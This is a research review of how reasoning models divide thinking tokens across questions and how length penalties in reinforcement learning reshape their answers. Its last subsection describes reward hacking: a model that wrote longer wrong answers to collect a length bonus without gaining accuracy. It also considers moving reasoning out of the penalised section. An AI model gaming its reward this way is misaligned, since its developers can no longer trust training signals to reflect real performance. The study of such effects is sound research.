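Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, ran exams of this kind with 5, 10 or 20 questions from all but the hardest levels of Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems graded for difficulty. The model is given all the questions and their points at the start and works on them in any order, in one chain of thought, until the budget runs out. It then answers in a separate turn that doesn't count towards the budget. Fan and colleagues tested seven models: two small ones that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of Qwen3, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4.

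The researchers estimated how much thinking each question got by splitting the chain of thought wherever the model wrote a question's label, such as "Q3", and counting the text that followed toward that question. They then correlated these estimates with three properties of the questions.

| Rank correlation of effort with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the list | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
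| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The first two rows come from exams with equally weighted questions in random order, and each row holds the other's property fixed. The third row comes from exams where Fan and colleagues randomly assigned each question between 1 and 15 points.

Position mattered most on the longer exams, but the models didn't just work down the list until they reached the limit. A model that did so and got through eight of 20 questions would show a correlation of about −0.8 between a question's position and the effort spent on it. The order in which the models worked followed the list more closely than their effort did, with a correlation that averaged 0.68 but was 0.91 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and only 0.40 for the largest Qwen3.

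Fan and colleagues read the falling correlation between effort and difficulty as a sign that the models react to difficulty once they have started a question and don't plan for it. They argue that if the models planned, the correlation would stay steady or strengthen when tokens are scarce. That seems wrong for exams where every question is worth the same number of points. When tokens are scarce, a good policy first drops the questions that need the most tokens, so the correlation should fall and perhaps even turn negative. The fall from 0.33 to 0.11 is therefore compatible with both good and bad allocation. It could also come from the many questions that the models never reached, which got no tokens however hard they were.

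On exams of 20 questions, the five smaller models did substantial work on 8.1 questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 4.7, hardly more than its 4.5 on exams of ten. Fan and colleagues don't give the size of the mathematics budget, but they tried to match its tightness in a second set of exams about computer code, where 3,000 tokens would cover about three typical questions. With a budget that tight, the best policy would also skip most of the questions, so working on only a few isn't necessarily a fault, and which questions a model chooses is more informative than how many.

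To judge that choice, Fan and colleagues gave each question to the same model by itself, with up to 40,960 tokens, and recorded how many it used. They defined the value density of question $i$ as

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} v_i / w_i & \text{if the model's answer was right} \\ 0 & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the question's points and $w_i$ the number of tokens used. This is the value per token of the example, estimated from one attempt. On ten-question exams with random points, they compared the questions that a model worked on with the same number of questions chosen for the highest density. The overlap was 0.59, which is what choosing at random would give. The overlap with the questions at the top of the list was 0.76.

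The models used about 32% of their tokens on questions they had got wrong when given each one alone. These made up 24% of the questions they worked on, so each took about 1.5 times as many tokens as the others, on average. Some of this use may have been reasonable, since a model might solve a question it failed once, and it can't know beforehand which attempts will fail. The share of tokens ranged from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for the smallest model.

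A model that can move tokens between questions should do at least as well as one that must split them equally. Fan and colleagues compared a shared token budget with an equal split on exams where harder questions were worth more. In the equal split, the model answered each question in a separate prompt with its share of the tokens. With five questions, models scored higher under the shared budget, by an average of 2.6 percentage points of the available score. With ten, the two methods were about level. With 20, all seven models scored lower under the shared budget, by an average of 5.0 points. The comparison slightly favors the equal split, because separate prompts also mean the model doesn't have to keep 20 questions apart in one long text.

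The results were similar on the code exams, where each question asked for the output of a short program. The four models tested followed the listed order almost perfectly (0.99), and their effort had almost no relation to the points (0.02). But these exams had no difficulty grades, so most of the evidence still comes from mathematics. None of the seven models is a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

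Splitting a chain by question labels is also only approximate, because a model may go back to question 2 while the latest label is still "Q5". A question counts as substantial work only if the model spent 200 tokens on it or came back to it. This excludes a question that the model solved straight through in 150 tokens, even though it would be one of the best choices on the exam. The exclusion could lower the measured overlap with the best-value questions, but it's unlikely to matter much because reasoning models seldom solve competition problems in so few tokens.

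### Changing only the points

One of Fan and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the models are sensitive to value, although the paper concludes that they are not. They listed the same questions from hardest to easiest under three scoring schemes and measured how closely each model followed that order. The columns below differ only in the points.

| Model | Hard questions worth most | All worth the same | Hard questions worth least |
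|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 imitator, 7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 imitator, 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

All five models followed the listed order least when the first questions were worth the fewest points. Qwen3-32B tended to work from the bottom up, which made sense because the last questions were the easiest and worth the most. Difficulty can't explain the change, because the questions and their order stayed the same. The points therefore influenced where the models started, except perhaps for the smallest model, which changed only slightly.

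This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero correlations under random points unless the pattern of points matters. The models may be able to detect that later questions are worth more when points rise steadily down the list, but fail when points are scattered, because they then have to compare all the questions and weigh each one's points against the amount of thinking it is likely to need.

The two DeepSeek-V4 models did worse here, although Fan and colleagues describe them as the strongest of the seven. When the hard, low-value questions came first, they still mostly worked from top to bottom (the correlation stayed near 0.6) and scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing from the same change.

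### Plans made in advance

Fan and colleagues also tested whether models allocate tokens better when prompted to think about allocation. They told the models that the questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan their token use wisely. On exams of 20 questions, the five smaller models then worked on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, and the share that got no tokens at all fell from 51% to 32%. But the models didn't get better at choosing where to use tokens. They followed the listed order almost as closely as before, and the already weak link between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that they could skip questions increased coverage by at most about half as much.

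Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, studied planning separately from problem solving. They gave a model about 30 problems and a token budget. Before solving any of the problems, the model had to list the ones it would attempt, in order, with a token allowance for each. They tested 20 models, including members of the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families, on mathematics, science, programming and expert knowledge. They tested ten of the models both with and without extended reasoning.

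The models never carried out their plans. Each had already attempted every problem once, and Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored its plan by looking up which attempts had succeeded and how many tokens they had used. In the main test, the budget was half of what all the attempts had used together, and every problem was worth one point. The score, called triage efficiency, is

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\text{plan}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

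Here $V_{\text{plan}}$ is the number of points the plan earns, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average for problems taken in random order, and $V_{\text{oracle}}$ is the most a planner could earn if it knew every outcome and how much thinking each problem would take. A plan that only matches random order scores 0, and a perfect plan scores 1.

When the allowances were advisory and each problem used the number of tokens on record, the average efficiency was 0.10, meaning that models chose and ordered problems barely better than chance. When the allowances were binding, the average fell to −0.60.

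The negative figure makes the plans look worse than they were. Under binding allowances, a plan earns nothing for a problem if the allowance is even one token shorter than the recorded attempt, and the problem uses up its full allowance either way. This rule doesn't apply to the random order in the formula, so −0.60 doesn't mean that a random plan would have beaten the models under the same conditions. A model that knew its allowance might also have written a shorter solution.

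A second comparison gives firmer evidence that models forecast their own token use badly. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept each plan's choice and order of problems but replaced its allowances with equal shares of the budget. This recovered 57% of the gap between the two scores, so on the whole the models' forecasts were worse than no forecasts. Giving each problem its recorded token use plus 20% recovered 89%. Efficiency under binding allowances was still negative in 66 of 71 pools made up entirely of problems the model had already solved, so uncertainty about which problems it could solve wasn't the main difficulty.

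Poor forecasts of thinking length are not very surprising in models trained with outcome rewards on single questions. The reward never depends on such a forecast, so the models get no practice in making one.

Extended reasoning did help with unanswerable questions. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta mixed some into the pools, the ten models left 47% of them out of their plans with extended reasoning and 26% without it. Reasoning models' long, circular responses to questions with missing facts would suggest a worse result, though the models still included more than half of the unanswerable questions even with extended reasoning. Every problem was worth one point, so these tests can't show whether the models would plan differently if some problems were worth more.

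### Training a model to skip

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to train the missing skill. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tests of three mathematics problems, one easy, one medium and one from the AIME, with a shared limit of 1,024 tokens. The model had to take the problems in the order given. Before each one, it either wrote a label predicting the length of the solution (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or marked the problem to be skipped.

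Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate its own successful attempts, with the length labels corrected to the number of tokens each attempt had used, and to skip problems it had failed in every sample. In the second, it trained on whole test papers by reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, the corrected method described earlier. It earned a point for a problem only if its answer was right and the predicted length matched the actual one.

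Zhao and colleagues also trained versions without the labels, rewarding only correct answers. The table gives the average number of problems solved, out of three, on exam papers with the AIME problem first. Training did not include the 512-token limit.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| Both stages, correct answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
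| Both stages with length prediction | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Rewarding correct answers was enough at the limit used in training, and predicting length helped only when the limit was tighter. An outcome reward can apparently improve performance under a shared budget without explicit training to predict length, as long as each scored attempt contains several problems under one limit.

Much of the improvement, however, came from the model getting better at answering three problems in one response, not from rationing. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which hardly constrains such short solutions, the full method still raised the average from about 0.64 to 1.13. That gain of 0.49 compares with 0.63 at 1,024 tokens and 0.78 at 512, and better allocation can account for only part of the extra gain at these tighter limits.

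Zhao and colleagues overstate the role of allocation in one of their other results. On multiple-choice tests, a model that had completed only the first stage of training got the easy question right 62% of the time when the hard one came first, up from 39% when the hard one came later. They attribute this to the tokens it saved by giving up on the hard question early. But the three answers together averaged about 140 to 155 tokens, and the smaller of the two budgets was 256, so the model was generally not short of tokens.

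The model learned to predict how long its solutions would be. Its labels matched the actual length in 87–92% of cases, which suggests that the poor forecasts in *TRIAGE* reflect a lack of training more than a fixed limit. The task was much easier, though, with a few broad categories and solutions of a few hundred tokens. Zhao and colleagues also started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model with chains of many thousands of tokens could learn the same thing. The model didn't learn to weigh points, because every problem counted equally in training. Zhao and colleagues applied a 3, 2 and 1-point scale only after the model had produced its answers.

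### Raising the stakes of one question

The value-of-computation rule also implies that a model should think longer about a single question when a right answer is worth more, as long as further thinking might help. An experimenter could easily test this by stating different stakes for the same question and counting the thinking tokens. There is little direct evidence, however, and the closest results are about the quality of a model's work and the choices it makes, rather than how long it thinks.

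*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured which outcomes models prefer and then offered them those outcomes for good work on essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done under an ordinary prompt 48.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The offers didn't improve the essays when the models could reason first, either. This doesn't rule out an effect on how long models think, because a model could have thought for longer without writing a better essay. The offers were also hypothetical, and a model might reasonably ignore a reward it will never receive.

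*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by a constant changed how often models cooperated, by as much as 0.636. The five models often changed in opposite directions, and much of the change came at small payoffs, where people would hardly notice a difference. The size of the payoffs clearly affected the models' behaviour, but not in the consistent way one would expect if the models were weighing the stakes.

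The usual form of GRPO can't train a model to prioritize more valuable questions, even if developers give those questions larger rewards. In the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 10 would make the mean and standard deviation ten times as large, so a right answer's advantage would still be +1.73. Dr. GRPO would preserve the difference in rewards because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Scoring whole exams would preserve it too, since a ten-point question affects the total ten times as much as a one-point question in the same exam.

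## What does a model learn when long answers are penalised?

With a length penalty, each additional token lowers the reward, so the model gains a reason to stop during training. It could learn to write less about everything, or to stop only where more thinking would add little. Both would shorten the average answer, so distinguishing them requires checking where the model used fewer tokens and whether its accuracy changed there.

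### Ways to charge for length

The simplest design charges the same price per token on every question. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts an amount proportional to length from the usual reward:

$$\text{reward} = \text{accuracy reward} - \alpha\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

$L$ is the length of the answer, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong answers also lose reward for being long, to discourage the model from wasting tokens on problems it can't solve. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) applies a length penalty only to right answers, which gives the model no reason to give up on a problem it never solves.

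Another option is to judge each answer's length against the other answers to the same question. Wu and colleagues put in this class the length penalty that the Kimi Team (2025) used in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on training a model for text and images. One simple measure of relative length is

$$\frac{L_k - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

which is 0 for the shortest answer in the group and 1 for the longest. With such a measure, 3,000 tokens can count as long for a sum and short for an olympiad problem. Its weakness is that the longest answer gets the full penalty even if all the answers are nearly equal in length.

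A cap works differently. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, took models that already wrote long chains and gave them further reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Answer length doesn't affect the reward below the cap, $L$, but an answer that needs more tokens gets no reward. Hou and colleagues lowered $L$ from 4,000 to 3,000 and then 2,000 so that the model could adapt to each limit before the next. After each stage, they continued training from the version that gave the shortest answers while keeping at least 90% of the original accuracy on older AIME exams, so they accepted some loss of accuracy in advance.

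Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, make the price depend on difficulty, which they estimate from the share of right answers in the group. A wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns

$$1 + (\beta\, w_{\text{hard}} - \alpha\, w_{\text{easy}})\,\sigma(\tilde{L})$$

Here $\tilde{L}$ is the answer's length relative to its group, in standard deviations, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The weight $w_{\text{easy}}$ rises from 0 to 1 as the share of right answers goes from 75% to 100%, and $w_{\text{hard}}$ rises from 0 to 1 as the share falls from 25% to 0. Length makes no difference when the share is between 25% and 75%. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.2. If all 16 answers in a group are right, an answer of average length earns 0.90, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. If only two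 are right, the longer right answer earns slightly more than the shorter one. The Adaptive Length Penalty, which the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, also scales its penalty by the success rate.

Wu, Xie and colleagues derive their design from the rule that a model should stop when the expected gain from more tokens falls below a threshold. The bonus they use, however, depends on a question's difficulty, and they connect it to the rule by assuming that harder questions gain at least as much from extra tokens as easier ones. This is false for problems the model has no chance of solving, though they note that the method can run without the assumption. The bonus does no direct harm on such problems, because a group of answers earns no reward if none is correct.

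In Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet's *Learning When to Think* (2026), the model chooses its own price. It begins each response with one of three labels, NoThink, Short or Long, and a right answer of $L$ tokens then earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.3 \times 0.99984^{L} & \text{NoThink} \\ 1.2 \times 0.99994^{L} & \text{Short} \\ 1 & \text{Long} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns the highest reward under the NoThink label up to about 800 tokens, under Short from there to about 3,000, and under Long beyond that. At 256 tokens, the reward is 1.25 under NoThink and 1.00 under Long. At 8,192 tokens, it is 0.35 under NoThink and still 1.00 under Long. During training, a NoThink answer longer than 1,024 tokens or a Short answer longer than 3,000 counted as wrong. The model has to choose a label from the question alone, before it starts thinking. Once it chooses Long, using more tokens doesn't reduce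 its reward.

The reward that comes closest to the value of computation is the one De Sabbata and colleagues built:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, L(z)$$

The first term is the log-probability the model gives to the right answer $y$ after reading the question $x$ and writing the chain $z$. The second is the log-probability it gives to the same answer with no chain, so the difference measures how much the chain helped. The last term is the penalty for the chain's length. De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four chains per question, kept those that scored above the question's average, and trained the original model to imitate them. They repeated this for five rounds and did not use GRPO. They trained two small Llama models, which wrote chains of a couple of hundred tokens, far shorter than those of a reasoning model.

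### What group scoring does to a penalty

Group scoring uses only differences between answers to the same question, and this can change what a penalty does. Suppose a model writes four right answers to an easy question, with 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, and each token lowers the reward by a small amount $c$. The mean reward is $1 - 1{,}250c$ and the standard deviation is about $559c$. For the shortest answer, GRPO computes

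$$\frac{(1 - 500c) - (1 - 1{,}250c)}{559c} = \frac{750c}{559c} \approx 1.34$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty coefficient $c$, so the four advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 unless the penalty is so small that the constant added to the denominator matters. *APR* (2026) makes the same point about groups in which every answer is right. Training therefore makes two correct answers less probable, whereas without a penalty all four advantages would have been zero. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) traces this to the zero-sum structure of group scoring.

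When a group includes wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the standard deviation, so a small penalty has little effect. The table uses the illustrative penalty from earlier, 0.03 per thousand tokens, and the same four lengths. In the second row, the 1,000- and 1,500-token answers are wrong.

| Group | Advantage at 500 tokens | Advantage at 2,000 tokens | Difference | Difference without dividing |
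|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four right | +1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 | 0.045 |
| Only these two right | +1.04 | +0.95 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The same length penalty pushes the model towards shorter answers about thirty times as strongly on the question that it always solves. A uniform penalty can therefore have its strongest effect on easy questions, even when the reward has no term for difficulty.

This effect disappears without the division, because the pressure is then the same in both groups, as the last column shows. CODA only subtracts the mean, and so do Kassenaar and colleagues, who dropped the division because it turns tiny differences in length into full-strength updates and diverts training from harder problems. The effect also disappears if training discards groups in which every answer is right, as it does in DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

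If the penalty applies to wrong answers too, a group in which all four are wrong gets the same advantages as one in which all are right. Training then favours shorter answers just as strongly on problems the model never solves. That makes sense if the model can't solve the problem, but a group of wrong answers isn't enough to establish that. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail 16 times in a row about 72% of the time.

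Dropping the division also has a drawback, because the length penalty can then shrink a right answer's advantage. Suppose only one answer in four is right, it has 2,000 tokens, and the penalty is a steep 0.3 per thousand tokens on right answers only. The right answer earns 0.4, and subtracting the group's mean leaves an advantage of 0.30, compared with 0.75 if there were no penalty. With the division, its advantage is +1.73 in both cases. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a related problem in which wrong answers pull down the average length that a right answer is implicitly compared with, so right answers to hard questions lose too much credit.

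De Sabbata and colleagues' reward loses a term in the same way. The probability of the right answer without a chain is the same for all four chains sampled for a question, so subtracting the question's average reward cancels it. The comparison with answering directly is what makes the reward a value of computation, but it doesn't affect which chains the model learns to imitate. The remaining terms favour chains that make the right answer probable in few tokens. They can still teach a model to write less where a chain adds little, as long as some of the sampled chains are short enough to show that it adds little.

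### Cutting only the longest answers

Wu and colleagues' remedy for the length shift, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, has no length term in the reward. It acts only when all 32 sampled answers to a question are right. It then computes a cutoff from their lengths,

$$T = \text{mean length} + 3 \times \text{standard deviation}$$

and cuts off any answer that exceeds it by at least 32 tokens. The program grades the shortened answer again, and since the final answer is usually gone, it now counts as wrong. If this happens to one answer in 32, that answer's advantage is about −5.57 and each of the others gets +0.18. A group that would have had no effect on the model now strongly discourages its longest answer. The method alters fewer than 0.5% of all answers and leaves questions that the model sometimes fails alone.

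Wu and colleagues trained models this way on mathematics problems, starting from three sizes of the models DeepSeek had built to imitate R1. They also capped answers during training at 8,000 tokens in one version and 4,000 in another. The table includes DeepScaleR, which was made by training the smallest of these models further with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
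|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 30.0% | 15,498 | 84.0% | 5,483 |
| 1.5B, DeepScaleR | 40.3% | 9,430 | 88.9% | 3,102 |
| 1.5B, truncation, 4,000 cap | 43.1% | 3,342 | 89.2% | 1,249 |
| 1.5B, truncation, 8,000 cap | 52.2% | 5,151 | 89.9% | 1,423 |
| 7B, original | 55.1% | 13,088 | 92.2% | 4,026 |
| 7B, truncation, 4,000 cap | 54.8% | 2,958 | 93.4% | 1,008 |
| 7B, truncation, 8,000 cap | 62.6% | 4,903 | 94.3% | 1,293 |
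| 32B, original | 72.4% | 10,299 | 94.3% | 3,557 |
| 32B, truncation, 4,000 cap | 65.3% | 2,622 | 94.5% | 861 |
| 32B, truncation, 8,000 cap | 73.2% | 4,151 | 95.0% | 1,369 |

Under the tighter cap, the 1.5B model used 78% fewer tokens on the AIME and its accuracy rose to 43.1%. Most of that gain could come from further training of any kind rather than from shorter thinking, since DeepScaleR reached 40.3% without any truncation of outliers.

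Wu and colleagues also ran the 8,000-token version without truncation. It scored 51.5% on the AIME with 6,879 tokens, compared with 52.2% and 5,151 tokens with truncation. So truncation accounts for about 1,700 of the roughly 10,300 tokens saved, and the cap and other parts of the training account for the rest. The saving from truncation is still useful, because accuracy on the AIME didn't fall. On the easier AMC exams, truncation also saved 1,700 tokens, but accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

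The restriction to fully solved questions seems to matter more for accuracy than for length. When Wu and colleagues truncated outliers in every group, answers were about as short, at 5,071 tokens, but AIME accuracy fell to 47.8%. Training is also sensitive to the cutoff, and it collapsed when the cutoff was one or two standard deviations above the mean.

For the 32B model, the tighter cap lowered AIME accuracy by 7.1 points, while the looser one barely changed it. The version trained with the looser cap used about 1,500 more tokens than the one trained with the tighter cap and was 7.9 points more accurate, a gain of roughly five points per thousand tokens. That is above the illustrative threshold of three points per thousand, so the extra tokens were worth writing. On MATH-500, loosening the cap added about 500 tokens but only half a point of accuracy.

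### Shorter everywhere, or only where it is safe?

A model that had learned to allocate thinking by expected gain would probably not cut the same proportion of its tokens from every kind of problem. The table shows how much shorter answers became on four sets of mathematics problems, ordered from easiest to hardest.

| Training | Compared with | GSM8K | MATH | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
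| ThinkPrune, 1.5B | Original model | – | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Truncation, 4,000 cap, 1.5B | Original model | – | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Truncation, 8,000 cap, 1.5B | Original model | – | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| Uniform penalty, 8B | GRPO alone | 53% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| CODA, 8B | GRPO alone | 62% | 25% | 17% | 1% |

ThinkPrune and the tighter truncation run shortened answers by nearly the same proportion on every problem set. These models still write more on hard problems, but they did so before this training, which mostly scaled down the existing pattern. Wu and colleagues describe their models as thinking at length on hard problems and cutting their answers to simpler ones. The run with the looser cap gives this some support because it shortened MATH answers slightly more than AIME answers, but the difference is small for a model that has learned which problems benefit from longer thinking.

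Hou and colleagues also noticed that their models exceed the cap they were trained under. After the last stage, with a cap of 2,000 tokens, the 1.5B model averaged 5,631 tokens on the AIME. They take this as a sign that the model can still think deeply about difficult questions. The result also suggests how the proportional cut might arise. The model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt runs past the cap. It must therefore learn to be brief from questions that some attempts finish within the cap, and the habit may then spread to the rest, like the length shift in reverse.

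CODA changed the allocation much more. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the 8B model used 203 tokens, compared with 812 after GRPO alone, and was equally accurate. On the AIME it used about as many tokens as the GRPO model and scored about as well. Wu, Xie and colleagues say that CODA uses more tokens on hard problems, and it did so on the hardest questions when they sorted them by the model's own success rate. But its average token count on the AIME was no higher than GRPO's at any of the three model sizes. The bonus seems to have done more to keep long chains from being shortened than to lengthen them.

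Much of CODA's pattern also appears with the uniform penalty, which shortened answers by 53% on GSM8K and 9% on the AIME. The larger cut on easier questions would follow from the derivation above if that run divided by the standard deviation. A simpler reason to expect it is that nothing offsets the penalty on an easy question, whereas on a hard one some of the longer attempts earn the reward for a right answer. The comparison with GRPO alone isolates the penalty better than the first three rows, because those rows include everything that further training under a cap changed.

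Kassenaar and colleagues give more direct evidence that a model can learn to sort problems. Their 1.5B model mostly wrote the label NoThink on the easiest level of MATH-500 and Long on the hardest, though training never used the levels. A correction during training pushed the model towards using all three labels, but it didn't determine which questions got which label. Answers on MATH-500 became 41% shorter, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

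Allocating thinking by difficulty is still different from allocating it by expected gain, as the results on GSM8K show. The model used 76% fewer tokens there, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. It lost 3.4 percentage points per thousand tokens saved, compared with 0.7 on MATH-500. If saving a thousand tokens is worth losing up to three points of accuracy, the cut on MATH-500 was worth making and the larger cut on GSM8K was not. The model made its largest cuts on the questions that looked easiest, even though thinking added more accuracy per token there.

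De Sabbata and colleagues came closer to testing for expected gain. They called a question easy if the original model answered it correctly without a chain of thought, since thinking then had little to add. For comparison, they trained the same models with STaR, an older method that teaches a model to imitate chains of thought that led to right answers, whatever their length.

| Model | Training | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions | How much shorter on easy ones |
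|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
| Llama 3B | Value-of-computation reward | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
| Llama 8B | Value-of-computation reward | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |

The smaller model shortened its answers by 44% on the easy questions and 26% on the hard ones, so it seems to have learned to adjust length to difficulty. The larger 8B model shortened its answers by 31% on both, so it learned only to be brief. Both models were slightly more accurate on average than when trained with STaR. De Sabbata and colleagues present the method as teaching adaptive reasoning, but their results for the 8B model don't show this.

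A limit on answer length during testing can also make the saving on hard problems look smaller than it is. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method shortened the answers of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 67% on GSM8K and 20% on AIME 2025. But they limited every answer to about 8,000 tokens, and before this training the model averaged 7,442 on the AIME. Many of those answers must have been cut off at the limit, so the true saving on hard problems was probably larger. Accuracy on the AIME rose from 8 problems in 30 to 13, presumably in part because more answers finished within the limit.

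The difficulty term in that method can't easily explain the pattern either. Wan and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from how long another model's answer is, and subtract

$$\min\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{L}{9{,}000}\right) \times (\text{difficulty} + 0.8)$$

with difficulty between 0.2 and 1.8. As printed, the formula charges up to 2.6 times as much per token on harder questions, which is the opposite of what they set out to do. If the code matches the formula, any tilt towards easy questions came from somewhere else.

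Their results do help to show which part of a chain disappears. In the same Qwen3 model's answers to MATH-500, the right answer first appeared 31% of the way through before training and 51% of the way through afterwards. Multiplying these percentages by the average lengths suggests that the text after the first right answer shrank by roughly 70%, from 2,200 tokens to 660, and the text before it by roughly 30%. So the model dropped much of the checking that follows an answer and also found its answers in fewer tokens.

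### Accuracy on hard problems

Penalties that ignore expected gain tend to lower accuracy on the hardest problems first. Wu, Xie and colleagues compared GRPO with two penalties, the uniform one and another that is stronger on easy questions, at three model sizes and on two years of the AIME. Accuracy was lower with the penalty in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 5.0 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so any one of these differences could be noise, but it would be surprising for all 12 to be drops by chance. Weakening the penalty on hard questions therefore does not guarantee that a model stays as accurate on them. On SVAMP, GSM8K and MATH, the penalised models were within about a point of GRPO or ahead of it. On the AMC, which is harder than those sets but easier than the AIME, they were about level with GRPO at the smallest size and 2.2 to 4.1 points behind at the two larger sizes.

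The ThinkPrune results suggest that further training can hide such losses. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 29.4% to 27.1% for a 1.5B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, from 40.3% to 36.5% for DeepScaleR, and from 78.8% to 72.5% for QwQ-32B. Averaged over four benchmarks, the first model improved slightly and the other two lost two to three points. The first model had learned only by imitation and still had a lot to gain from reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B had already had that training, so they had fewer gains to offset what they lost by thinking less. The contrast between Wu and colleagues' 1.5B and 32B models under the tighter cap may have a similar explanation.

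Losing some accuracy can be worthwhile. QwQ-32B scored 6.3 points lower on the AIME but used about 6,200 fewer tokens, a loss of roughly one point per thousand tokens saved. That is a good trade under the illustrative penalty of three points per thousand tokens, but a bad one if a right answer is worth ten times as much. The penalty is fixed during training, though how much a right answer matters varies from one use to another.

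Length penalties under GRPO tend to make accuracy collapse abruptly, often early in training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Wan and colleagues saw MATH-500 accuracy peak at about 94.5% after 20 steps and slip to about 92% by step 60, while answers kept getting shorter. They stopped there because accuracy dropped sharply just afterwards. A model that had learned when to stop thinking should settle at some length, but this one kept shortening its answers past the point where it could still solve the problems. That looks more like the effect of continuing pressure towards brevity.

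### New tasks

Most of these models were trained only on mathematics, yet their answers on other tasks also became shorter. Wu and colleagues tested theirs on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems. With the looser cap, the 1.5B model's answers went from 13,706 tokens to 6,903, and its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 22.6%. The 7B model's answers also became shorter and more accurate. DeepScaleR's answers had also become much shorter on mathematics, but on HumanEval, a set of simpler programming tasks, they grew slightly, from 4,377 tokens to 4,657. The brevity it learned was apparently tied more closely to mathematics.

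On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, CODA's 8B model wrote 40% less than the GRPO model and was just as accurate. It gets fewer than half of these questions right, so they are harder for it than the AMC problems, where it wrote only 17% less. This could mean the model had learned something about expected gain, since thinking longer may do little for a question that depends on knowledge. But the uniform penalty cut length on GPQA by about as much, also without reducing accuracy, so CODA's treatment of difficulty isn't needed to explain the result.

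Transfer is less reliable elsewhere. De Sabbata and colleagues tested their models on MMLU-CF, a broad multiple-choice test held out of training. The 3B model did slightly better than with STaR, while the 8B model scored 36.4% against STaR's 40.2% and wrote 28% less. The intervals overlap a little, and the scores are adjusted for guessing. *From Stimuli to Minds* (2025), a study of psychological reasoning, tested two rewards meant to keep length within a desirable range. They worked reasonably well on the training data but gave limited results on new datasets. The researchers attribute this to the model learning reasoning lengths that fitted the training data too closely.

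### Gaming the penalty

A reward that depends on length gives a model a way to score higher without solving more problems. Wu, Xie and colleagues showed this by deliberately weakening their design, CODA, which normally gives a bonus for long answers to hard questions only if the answers are right. When they extended the bonus to wrong answers, the model could get it just by writing more. Its answers became much longer, and its accuracy on the AIME did not improve.

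A model might also reduce a penalty by moving its reasoning from the thinking section into the final answer. Wan and colleagues found little sign of this. In the longest responses, thinking made up 85.4% of the text before training and 86.1% after. But their penalty counts the whole response, so moving text would not have reduced it. A penalty on thinking tokens alone would be a better test.

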